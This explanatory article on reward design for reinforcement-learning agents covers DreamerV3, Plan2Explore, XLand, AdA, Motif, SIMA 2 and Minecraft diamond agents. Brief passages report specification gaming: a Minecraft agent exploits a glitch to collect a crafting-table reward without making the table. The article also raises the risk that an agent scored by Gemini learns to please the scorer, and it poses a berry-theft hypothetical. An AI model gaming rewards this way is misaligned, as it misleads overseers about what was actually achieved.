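Much of DreamerV3's learning does not depend on reward. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by blocking different training signals from shaping the world model's internal states. Performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing observations, and less on the signals from predicting reward and value. So most of what DreamerV3 knows about its world comes from predicting what it will observe, while reward determines how the actor uses that knowledge. Byrnes describes the brain similarly, with a large system that learns about the world and a small one that supplies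 rewards.

### One configuration for every reward scale

A point in Pong is worth 1, while the score in a good game of Video Pinball can reach hundreds of thousands. Developers usually adjust an algorithm's settings for each new kind of task, partly because reward sizes differ so much. DreamerV3 is designed to use the same settings for every task, so it was made less sensitive to the size of its rewards.

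They used a function called symlog, which compresses large numbers, positive or negative, and hardly changes small ones:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 0.01 into about 0.01, 100 into 4.6 and 10,000 into 9.2. Its inverse, symexp, recovers the original numbers. DreamerV3 applies symlog directly to observations that are lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles.

For rewards and values, the network spreads probability over a fixed set of points, or bins, that are spaced further apart the further they are from zero. They run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to +485 million. Suppose two neighbouring bins are at 1.72 and 6.39, and the correct value is 3. The training target puts 73% on the lower bin and 27% on the upper one, because their weighted average is 3. This is called a two-hot target, since two entries are above zero. The training signal depends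 on the probabilities rather than the size of the numbers, so a reward of a million doesn't cause a huge change to the network. The critic can also represent a situation that leads to either 0 or 100, whereas a single number could only give the average. MuZero had already used a similar method in Atari, with evenly spaced bins and a different compression function.

The actor also needs to balance reward against exploration. DreamerV3 encourages exploration with an entropy bonus. Entropy, H, measures how evenly the actor spreads its probability over the available actions. It is 0 if the actor is certain to take one action, and with 18 equally likely actions it is ln 18, or 2.89. At each imagined step, training increases the following quantity:

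(R − v) / max(1, S) × ln π(a) + η × H

Here π(a) is the probability of the action the actor took. The first part makes the action more likely if its return R was higher than the critic's estimate v, and less likely if it was lower. The second part is the entropy bonus, whose weight η is always 0.0003. S is the range of recent returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile so that a few extreme episodes don't distort it, and smoothed over time. The algorithm divides by S only if S is above 1.

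The table shows three cases. In each, an action did better than the critic expected by half the range of returns.

| Range of returns (S) | Better than expected by | After scaling | Without the floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |

With a range of 200, the scaled advantage is 0.5, far larger than the entropy bonus of at most 0.0003 × 2.89, or about 0.0009, so the actor quickly learns to favour the better action. With a range of 0.1, the floor makes the push towards that action ten times weaker than it would otherwise be. The actor can still learn from a small reward if it is real and consistent, but it learns more slowly.

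The last row is like the start of a game, when the agent has found no points. A difference of 0.00025 between the predicted returns of two actions is then probably an error in the networks. Without the floor, the algorithm would magnify it to 0.5, and the actor would commit to an arbitrary action. With the floor, the difference stays at 0.00025, which is small enough for the entropy bonus to matter. The two parts of the formula balance when the action with the higher predicted return is e^(0.00025/0.0003), or about 2.3, times as likely as the other, so the agent keeps trying both.

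Hafner and colleagues found that the usual alternatives did not work with one setting across all their tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation, for example, greatly magnifies rare rewards, because the standard deviation is then close to zero. Another method keeps the average entropy at a fixed target, but agents using it explored slowly when rewards were rare and reached lower scores when rewards were frequent.

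### More than 150 tasks

The team tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, using one graphics processor for each agent. The tasks include Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes, and Minecraft, where the agent collected diamonds without human demonstrations. Some of the 3D tasks are games of laser tag against other players, but the agent still learned from the benchmark's own reward.

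DreamerV3's median score across 57 Atari games was 830% of human performance after 200 million frames, according to the preprint. With the same amount of play, MuZero scored 693% and PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, scored 180%. MuZero has also scored 2,041%, but after 20 billion frames. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, DreamerV3 scored 71% of human performance after 100 million steps, and the model-free agent IMPALA scored 66% after a billion. EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero, outscored DreamerV3 when agents could play each Atari game for only two hours, although its developers had changed the test to restart levels early.

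### Is an entropy bonus a kind of curiosity?

An entropy bonus resembles an intrinsic reward in that it encourages exploration and doesn't depend on the task. If it counts as one, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 combine task reward with intrinsic reward, as Agent57 does.

However, the bonus does not measure novelty, surprise or learning, so a familiar room can give as large a bonus as one the agent has never seen. The critic's predicted return also excludes the bonus, so the agent has no incentive to seek out places where it would be larger. While developing DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues tried including entropy in the critic's value, which would have created such an incentive, but they left it out of the final agent.

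Test results also suggest that the entropy bonus, which keeps an agent's actions varied, is a poor substitute for curiosity. BSuite is a set of small environments that test specific abilities, scored from 0 to 1. DreamerV3 had the best overall average in the preprint's comparison, but its exploration score was 0.01. Bootstrapped DQN, an older agent that explores by using several different value estimates, scored 0.68. In Atari, DreamerV3 scored 0 in Pitfall! and 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, less than half the human benchmark.

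### Plan2Explore swaps the reward

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that uses the first Dreamer as its learner but starts without a task. It explores for an intrinsic reward and builds a world model. The developers then choose a task, and the agent learns it inside that model.

The intrinsic reward comes from five small networks that all predict the same thing, an encoded version of the next image. They start with different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. Their disagreement is the reward:

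r = [(μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ₅ − μ̄)²] / 4

Here μ₁ to μ₅ are the five predictions and μ̄ is their average. Suppose a lamp switches on (1) or off (0) at random. At first the networks might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a reward of 0.075. After enough training they all predict 0.5, so the reward is zero. A reward for prediction error would never fall to zero here, so disagreement is one answer to the noisy-TV problem. The idea comes from *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), and Sekar and colleagues showed that disagreement approximates how much the agent can expect to learn from an action.

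Plan2Explore combines this disagreement reward with planning. Many curiosity rewards measure novelty only after the agent has reached a new situation. Plan2Explore can also calculate disagreement in imagined situations, so its actor learns to head for places where the world model is likely to be uncertain. When the agent could look only one step beyond its stored experience, its average score on eight tasks fell from 644 to 259.

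To set a task, the developers supply a reward function and use it to label the stored experience. The agent trains a reward predictor on these labels, then trains a new actor and critic in imagination. In the strictest test, called zero-shot, the agent had no further contact with the environment before evaluation. The table shows average scores after 3.5 million steps on the same 20 control tasks that the first Dreamer learned.

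| How the agent gathered experience | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 |
| Plan2Explore, rewarded for disagreement | 564 |
| Same learner, rewarded for prediction error | 489 |
| Random actions | 342 |

Plan2Explore thus reached 81% of Dreamer's average without seeing any task reward while exploring. Sekar and colleagues say it "almost matches" Dreamer, which overstates its results on some tasks. It scored 183 against Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged body walk, and random actions beat it on all three tasks that involved spinning or turning an object with a finger. But it beat Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop, scoring 433 against 337. When it could also practise each task for 150,000 steps, it averaged 644 on eight tasks, compared with 700 for Dreamer.

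A further experiment showed that reward also affects what a world model learns. The researchers trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its experience to train for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as badly on these new tasks as an agent that had gathered its experience at random. Because it was rewarded for running forwards, it had mostly collected experience of that, and its model was of little use for anything else. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

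Sekar and colleagues changed the reward without redesigning the learner. In principle, a developer could do the same with a social reward, if someone could write one that returns a suitable number. The developer can choose any such reward, but good results aren't guaranteed, as the zero scores in Pitfall! show.

That supports one part of Byrnes's prediction, that the builders of a brain-like learner could choose its rewards separately from its learning algorithm. MuZero and Dreamer are weaker evidence about which rewards those builders would choose, since the agents' benchmarks already came with rewards.

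### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents mostly follow the same pattern. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes planning agents that score imagined futures with a reward predictor and a value function, much as MuZero and Dreamer do. Dreamer 4, the newest agent in Hafner's series, also trains in imagined futures, but its data is recorded Minecraft play.

Some developers have added curiosity to world-model agents. Simulus, from *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), combines an intrinsic reward with several other improvements. Its developers found that the intrinsic reward helped it learn from less experience in tests on Atari games with little playing time, simulated control tasks and Craftax, a survival game on a 2D grid. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies Plan2Explore's approach to self-driving cars, training DreamerV3 on disagreement alone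 before the agent receives any driving task.

Other developers get useful behaviour from people or from pretraining instead. Hansen's *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* presents Newt, which first learns from demonstrations and then practises 200 control tasks, each with a written instruction. Agima, from *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), uses a single model to reason in language and generate images. Before acting, it proposes an action and generates a picture of the likely result. It learns the basics from examples, and then reinforcement learning, with rewards only for the task, improves its decisions about when to imagine more alternatives and which ones to consider.

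## What do open-ended learning systems reward?

Open-ended learning means training an agent on a large or growing set of tasks, with no single final objective. The best-known systems give the agent an ordinary task reward for reaching a stated goal. They search for novelty through the choice of training tasks, called the curriculum. More recently, developers have used language models to propose the tasks, score the attempts, or both.

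Researchers do not agree on what makes an environment open-ended. Some recent definitions depend on whether an agent keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could do this forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward, and call the environment open-ended if an agent can keep reaching rewards that require more knowledge, at a steady rate. A row of eight slot machines is not open-ended by this definition, because three bits are enough to identify the best one.

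### Obstacle courses of the right difficulty

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. Each walker gets a reward for moving forward without falling. POET starts with an easy course and adds others in three steps:

1. It copies a course whose walker is doing well and changes it at random, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump.
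2. It tests a walker on the new course. A score below a lower limit means that the course is too hard to learn from at present, and a score above an upper limit means that it is too easy. POET discards the course in both cases.
3. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from earlier ones, and keeps the most unusual.

POET also tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. A walker that has learned to clear stumps may be a better starting point for a course with gaps than the walker that trained there.

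POET uses the novelty ranking in the third step to choose courses. Although the ranking resembles a curiosity reward, a walker gets no extra reward for being on an unusual course or moving in an unusual way.

### XLand pays while a goal is true

DeepMind's XLand applies a similar division of labour to a much larger set of tasks. It is a simulated 3D world of ramps and platforms, containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent that could attempt tasks it had never seen, so they needed to generate goals automatically.

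They built the goals from predicates, which are simple statements that are either true or false at any moment. A predicate might be that the agent is holding a purple sphere, or that a black cube is on the red floor. The available relations are being near, on, seeing and holding, together with their opposites. A goal lists one or more options, and each option lists the predicates that must all be true at once. Here is an example from the paper:

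(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow sphere)
OR
(I am near the yellow sphere AND I see the opponent AND the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

If a true predicate counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is:

r = max over options of (min over the predicates in that option)

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 on every step when its goal holds and 0 on every other step. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. One attempt at this goal might go as follows.

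| Steps | What happens | Reward per step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | The agent searches for the spheres | 0 | 0 |
| 301–600 | It stands by the yellow sphere, holding the purple one | 1 | 300 |
| 601–630 | The opponent uses a gadget that sends the purple sphere back to its starting place | 0 | 300 |
| 631–900 | The agent stays by the yellow sphere and watches the opponent | 1 | 570 |

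Picking up the purple sphere earns nothing by itself, because there is no partial credit. The agent knows its goal but does not observe its reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

### Goals that involve other players

Many XLand games have two or three players, each with its own goal and no knowledge of the others' goals. In hide and seek, the seeker tries to see the hider, and the hider tries to stay out of the seeker's sight. In a fully cooperative game, the players have the same goal, such as bringing a yellow pyramid close to a yellow sphere.

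Stooke and colleagues measure a game's competitiveness as the share of rewarding combinations of true and false predicates in which some players receive a reward and others do not. This share is 1 for hide and seek and 0 for the cooperative game. Even in cooperative games, the agent's reward depends on the spheres and pyramids and has no term for how well the other player is doing.

The trained agent nevertheless sometimes behaved considerately. In one test game, it could place either of two spheres on a target floor, while the other player's goal required one of those spheres to be somewhere else. With more training, the agent more often chose the sphere the other player didn't need, even though this did not increase its average reward in that game. In a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, it increasingly cooperated with copies of itself but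 tended to dominate versions from very early in training.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. If so, the agent had learned when cooperation works, which is useful around other players but is not the same as caring about them. A social drive, in Byrnes's sense, would make the reward depend directly on the other player's situation.

### Choosing the tasks and the agents

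Most randomly generated XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn much from. The developers therefore compared the agent with a control policy that acted at random. Each played a proposed task ten times, and the task entered training only if it met three conditions:

- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent usually beat the control policy by some margin.
- The control policy did badly.

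In the paper's example settings, a task passes only if the agent beats the control by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, the control averages less than 5, and the agent never scores above 450. A task would pass if the agent scored about 40 and the control about 1, but it would fail once the agent had improved enough to score 600.

Fixed limits that suit a beginner might hold back an expert, so the developers used population-based training to adjust them. They trained several agents at once, each with its own limits and learning rate. The algorithm periodically compared two agents' scores, from their worst tasks up to their median task. If one agent scored at least as high throughout that range and higher somewhere in it, the algorithm replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and made small changes to the copy's settings. This process selects for broad ability because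 high scores on a few tasks cannot make up for failure on many others.

The developers repeated the process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents.

In the first two generations, the developers also changed the reward. An agent that has satisfied its goal has a reason to leave everything alone, since any change might end the reward. To encourage more experimentation, they rewarded it for changing whether the goal was true:

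r = |reward on this step − reward on the previous step|

In what Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play, an agent told to bring a cube to a sphere earns 1 for bringing them together, then 1 for separating them, and so on. Like a curiosity reward, this encourages exploration, but it depends on the stated goal rather than on novelty. They went back to the ordinary reward from the third generation on.

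| Result on unseen test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Here 100% is an estimate of the best achievable score, based on other trained agents. People could not do the remaining 5% of tasks either, mostly because those tasks required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

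In the later generations, removing the curriculum's task filter hurt performance more than removing any other component the developers tested. The score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65% without the filter. It fell by about 20% without population-based training, and by roughly another 30% when the developers also replaced a network component designed around XLand's goals. Early in training, an agent with neither the filter nor self reward-play learned nothing useful.

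### AdA has to discover the rules

DeepMind trained a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), in an extended version of XLand. This version, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), kept the reward for satisfying a goal and added production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When objects meet the condition, the new ones replace them. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube are brought close together, a purple cube might replace them.

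Suppose AdA's goal is to hold a purple cube, but the world does not contain one. AdA must make the cube by combining other objects according to a rule. The developers may hide the whole rule, showing AdA only that one exists, or they may hide just one of the objects in it or the relation between them. AdA then has to try combinations, and a wrong one may destroy an object needed to make the cube.

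AdA gets no bonus for experimenting, but what it learns can help it earn more task reward later. Each episode gives it several short trials at the same task, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. If it spends the first of four trials finding the right pair of objects, and can then satisfy the goal for 60 steps in each of the other three, it earns a total reward of 180. An agent that does not experiment might earn nothing in any of the four. Training on many such tasks can therefore teach exploration through the task reward alone.

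AdA's developers tried two ways of choosing its training tasks. One resembled XLand's filter but compared AdA with a policy that did nothing. The other, prioritised level replay, estimates AdA's regret on a task, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible reward. The best possible reward for a new task is unknown, so regret has to be approximated. Candidate measures included errors in AdA's value predictions and errors in its learned model of the world. Prediction error, which other agents receive as a curiosity reward, would here determine which tasks AdA practises.

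The algorithm keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Part of the time it trains AdA on a task from the archive. Otherwise it draws a new task at random, and if the new task has a higher estimate than the lowest-ranked task in the archive, it replaces that task. The algorithm estimates regret only on the final trial, after AdA has had a chance to experiment, so a task that AdA can work out within a few trials drops out even if AdA fails it at first.

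Both methods did much better than choosing tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. The tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method was designed to increase complexity.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the unseen single-player test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly from trial to trial as human players did, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in training.

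The Adaptive Agents Team trained a separate version of AdA on a mixture of single-player tasks and tasks with a partner who had the same goal. This version learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall. The team gave no reward for this beyond the one for the shared goal.

AdA is also model-based. Its network learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy up to four steps ahead, somewhat as MuZero's does. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn with a predictive model too, and AdA's developers got such a learner to explore without rewarding it for curiosity.

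### Asking a language model what is interesting

Difficulty is a limited guide to what is worth learning. An agent might make steady progress at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and a curriculum based on progress could keep it on such tasks for a long time. OMNI, a 2023 system from Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to predict which other tasks people would find interesting, given the ones the agent already does well. It combines these predictions with a measure of learning progress to choose the next task. The agent still gets its reward for completing tasks.

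OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", uses a language model to help choose tasks. People have written a great deal about what they find new, useful or tedious, and a language model can apply some of that to tasks nobody has rated. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, also gets its curriculum from a language model.

### Motif learns a reward from preferences

Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model's judgement in the reward itself. The language model reads descriptions of two pieces of gameplay, A and B, and picks the better one. A smaller network then learns a score R that agrees with these choices, much as developers train reward models on human preferences. It treats the probability that the language model prefers A as:

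P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then receives the network's score as an intrinsic reward, usually alongside the task reward. The language model does not need to run while the agent plays.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, compared their own method with Motif and found that Motif failed. They trained agents on a series of tasks, such as fetching a key or opening a door, in simple grid worlds. In each environment, a language model compared 5,000 pairs of moments without being told the agent's task. The reward network trained on the language model's choices predicted unseen choices with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance.

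In one comparison, the agent had the same view in both cases, but it did nothing in A and tried to pick up an object in B. The language model preferred A because picking things up would not help with a "goto task", though the description mentioned no such task. If the real task had been to pick up the object, A would have been the wrong choice. Across the dataset, 78.8% of the model's answers referred to a goal or task it had not been given.

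Dai and colleagues point out that Motif can work in games where losing health or gaining resources shows how well a player is doing, whatever the task. In their grid worlds, turning left or picking up a key is good or bad only in relation to a goal. They did not repeat Motif's original experiments, so their result is evidence about one condition the method needs: a judge must be able to recognise good play without knowing the goal.

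### Gemini sets the tasks and marks the attempts

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D video games, avoids this problem by giving the judge both the instruction and a video of the attempt. The agent is a version of the Gemini model that takes the screen as input and controls the game with keyboard and mouse actions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training it first on recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, each task had an automatic check for success, and the agent earned a reward for a correct attempt or answer. Some tasks added shaping rewards to make the agent better at following instructions.

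Writing such checks for every task in every game would be impractical, so the developers used two more Gemini models for practice in new games. One proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation. The other scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

The SIMA Team says that the score reflects several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The developers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired attempts.

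SIMA 2 went through this process in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of its earlier training. The test began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the success threshold on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

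But Gemini gave both the scores that the agent trained on and the scores that measured its improvement, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini scores highly rather than what a person would count as success. Progress through the game is better evidence because it does not depend on Gemini's scores. In a second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks and concentrated on skills that the agent was bad at, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. When people then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 had and built a shelter within an hour.

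The third test used Genie 3, a world model that generates realistic scenes the agent can move through. The agent practised in city scenes and improved on nearly all of its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, and Gemini again did the scoring.

Despite its general knowledge, Gemini played poorly without this kind of training. The unmodified Flash-Lite model, on which SIMA 2 is based, succeeded 3.2% of the time on the team's automatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Pro model succeeded 7.0% of the time.

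### Thirty hours without a reward

A capable agent may not need a reward to find things to do. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed AI coding assistants on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The main experiment used 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on its own island for 30 hours. The agents got no task, score or reward, only a message to begin and automatic prompts to continue. Each island reset every hour, but the agents kept their written notes.

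The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments, and most discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes, a feature the designers had hidden. Six found that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the designers did not know. One agent spent most of its time drawing pictures with cubes and never climbed onto a platform.

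The researchers then gave these agents specific tasks and compared them with new copies that had no notes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the 13 new ones. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Notes could also hurt performance. One agent had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that entry.

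The agents did have some direction. In the main runs, a file described each as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. More importantly, the underlying model had already learned from human writing, which often describes towers, sports and experiments. Cloos and colleagues got varied exploration from such a model without a curiosity reward. Their result is much weaker evidence about the learner Byrnes has in mind, which starts without this knowledge and needs innate drives to get started.

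### Which human judgements enter the reward?

In POET, XLand and AdA, the developers coded their own judgements, such as that moving forward was good or that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard. A language model can supply judgements that nobody has to write down. OMNI uses human ideas about which activities are interesting, Motif uses whatever a language model has learned about good play, and SIMA 2's task setter judges what an agent could reasonably attempt next.

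These are mostly judgements about competence. People compared pairs of attempts for SIMA 2 and decided which had better carried out the instruction, so the scoring model learned to match their judgements of success. They were not asked whether the instruction was a good one or how the attempt affected anyone else. Suppose the instruction is to gather berries, and the quickest way is to take them from a villager's winter store. An agent that does so has completed the task without unnecessary actions. Gemini might still give it a lower score, since it was trained on plenty of human writing about theft, but neither of the criteria that the SIMA Team names would require this.

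A developer could write a one-sentence criterion about how the agent treats the villagers. This would put some concern for others into the reward before anyone works out how the brain does it, though it would not reproduce the brain's social drives. The agent would then learn from the scoring model's judgments of fair treatment, including any mistaken ones.

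## How have Minecraft agents been rewarded?

Minecraft lets players mine, build, fight or wander in a randomly generated world of blocks. It has no built-in score, so anyone who trains an agent to play it has to decide what to reward. Several teams gave their agents the same goal, obtaining a diamond, so their reward functions can be compared. Most of them rewarded the agent for collecting the items that lead to a diamond. None of the best-known agents received a curiosity reward, and several learned from human play instead.

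### The diamond task

Diamonds lie deep underground, and the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. Getting one from nothing takes a chain of steps:

1. Hit a tree until it yields logs, and turn the logs into planks.
2. Make sticks and a crafting table from the planks, then make a wooden pickaxe at the table.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe, and use it to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace.
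4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, and smelt it into ingots in the furnace.
5. Make an iron pickaxe from the ingots, then dig until a diamond turns up.

Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond has almost no chance of finding it by accident. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that a standard PPO agent with a diamond-only reward made negligible progress in Craftium, a similar game built for research.

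The MineRL competition, first held in 2019, turned the diamond task into a benchmark. Its environment rewards each of 12 milestones once per episode: log, planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond. The rewards rise from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond.

The organisers still considered the rewards sparse. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) lists efficient exploration, human examples and reward shaping as possible remedies. The organisers gave entrants recordings of human play, but no team obtained a diamond that year, according to the *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

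### VPT imitates people, then collects rewards

OpenAI's VPT was the first agent to make diamond tools using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player. These controls make exploration very hard because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is facing a tree. An agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

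*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) therefore began with imitation. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. A network learned from these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The researchers used this network to label 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos with actions, then trained a second network to imitate the labelled play. The second network could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table, but got no further towards a diamond.

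Reinforcement learning came next, with a diamond pickaxe as the goal and 10 minutes per episode. To write the reward function, the researchers worked backwards from the pickaxe and estimated how many of each item a player would need. They sorted the items into four tiers:

| Tier | Items | Reward available per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 for each kind of item, 8 in total |
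| Coal | Coal, torches | 2 for each kind, 4 in total |
| Iron | Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 for each kind, 12 in total |
| Diamond | Diamonds, diamond pickaxes | 8/3 per diamond and 8 per pickaxe, without limit |

For bulk items, the researchers divided the reward by the quantity needed. The agent gets 1/20 for each of its first 20 planks and nothing for the 21st, so all its planks together earn no more than one crafting table. An agent that collects everything up to the iron pickaxe earns 24. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe add another 16, and the agent can keep earning by getting more of either.

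Baker and colleagues point out that this reward can be deceptive. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs a crafting table again to make the stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that imitation helps here, because human players tend to take their tools with them. It also describes a clear case of specification gaming, in which a Minecraft agent found a glitch that triggered the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one.

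### A penalty for forgetting how people play

A network that has learned to smelt iron from videos can lose that skill while it practises chopping trees, long before it has any iron to smelt. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the imitated policy:

penalty = ρ × Σ π_human(a) × ln(π_human(a) / π(a))

Here π_human(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the imitated policy and the current agent give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the imitated policy attacks a tree with probability 0.9 and does something else with probability 0.1. If the agent comes to choose each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. With ρ at its starting value of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.07.

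The researchers multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each round of training, so it fell to about 0.027 after 4,000 rounds. The agent therefore stayed close to human habits early on and later had more freedom to pursue reward.

This penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to vary its actions. Baker and colleagues reasoned that when an agent has no idea which action is best, it is more likely to find something interesting by acting as a person would than by acting at random.

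Their experiments support this:

- An agent trained from scratch, with the item rewards and an entropy bonus, never learned to collect logs reliably.
- An agent that began from the imitated policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, for a reward of about 13.
- An agent that also imitated a set of videos about the early game reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.
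- The same agent without the KL penalty got stuck after logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

Human players with the same goal got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. VPT was about as good as they were at finding diamonds, but worse at crafting the diamond pickaxe.

### DreamerV3 gets one point per milestone

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human data. Hafner and colleagues used the 12 MineRL milestones but made each worth 1 point, whether it was a log or a diamond. They also added a small reward for health:

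r = (new milestones reached on this step) + 0.01 × (change in hearts)

The agent loses 0.01 for each heart of damage and gains 0.01 for each heart it recovers. If it loses six hearts and regains four before reaching the iron pickaxe, the 11th milestone, its total reward is 11 − 0.06 + 0.04, or 10.98.

The health reward works a little like pain, one of the innate drives in Byrnes's account of the brain. A full bar of ten hearts is worth only a tenth of a milestone, and Hafner and colleagues did not test whether the health reward helped. Even without this reward, the agent had a reason to stay alive, because death ended the episode and any chance of further milestones.

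All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. By the end of training, the agents were still finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, as the preprint by Hafner and colleagues reports. The researchers also trained three model-free algorithms on the task:

| Algorithm | Average reward per episode | Found a diamond in any run? |
|---|---|---|
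| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | Yes, in every run |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No |
| PPO | 5.1 | No |

The gap between DreamerV3 and the others comes from how they learn, since they were all after the same milestones.

Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control. Breaking a block can normally mean holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. An agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts, so they followed earlier work and made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could also craft an item with a single action, whereas VPT had to drag ingredients around a menu with the mouse.

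The original reward set-up also had a flaw. The MineRL environment ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, but the diamond sometimes fell to the ground and the agent had to pick it up. Many successful episodes therefore ended before the agent got its reward. In the corrected version, the episode continues until the agent dies or 30 minutes pass.

### Dreamer 4 learns what counts as success

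Dreamer 4, from September 2025, never plays the real game during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had commissioned for VPT and practises inside a world model. Since the real game isn't running to provide rewards, the agent also has to learn to predict them. Hafner and colleagues trained it in three phases.

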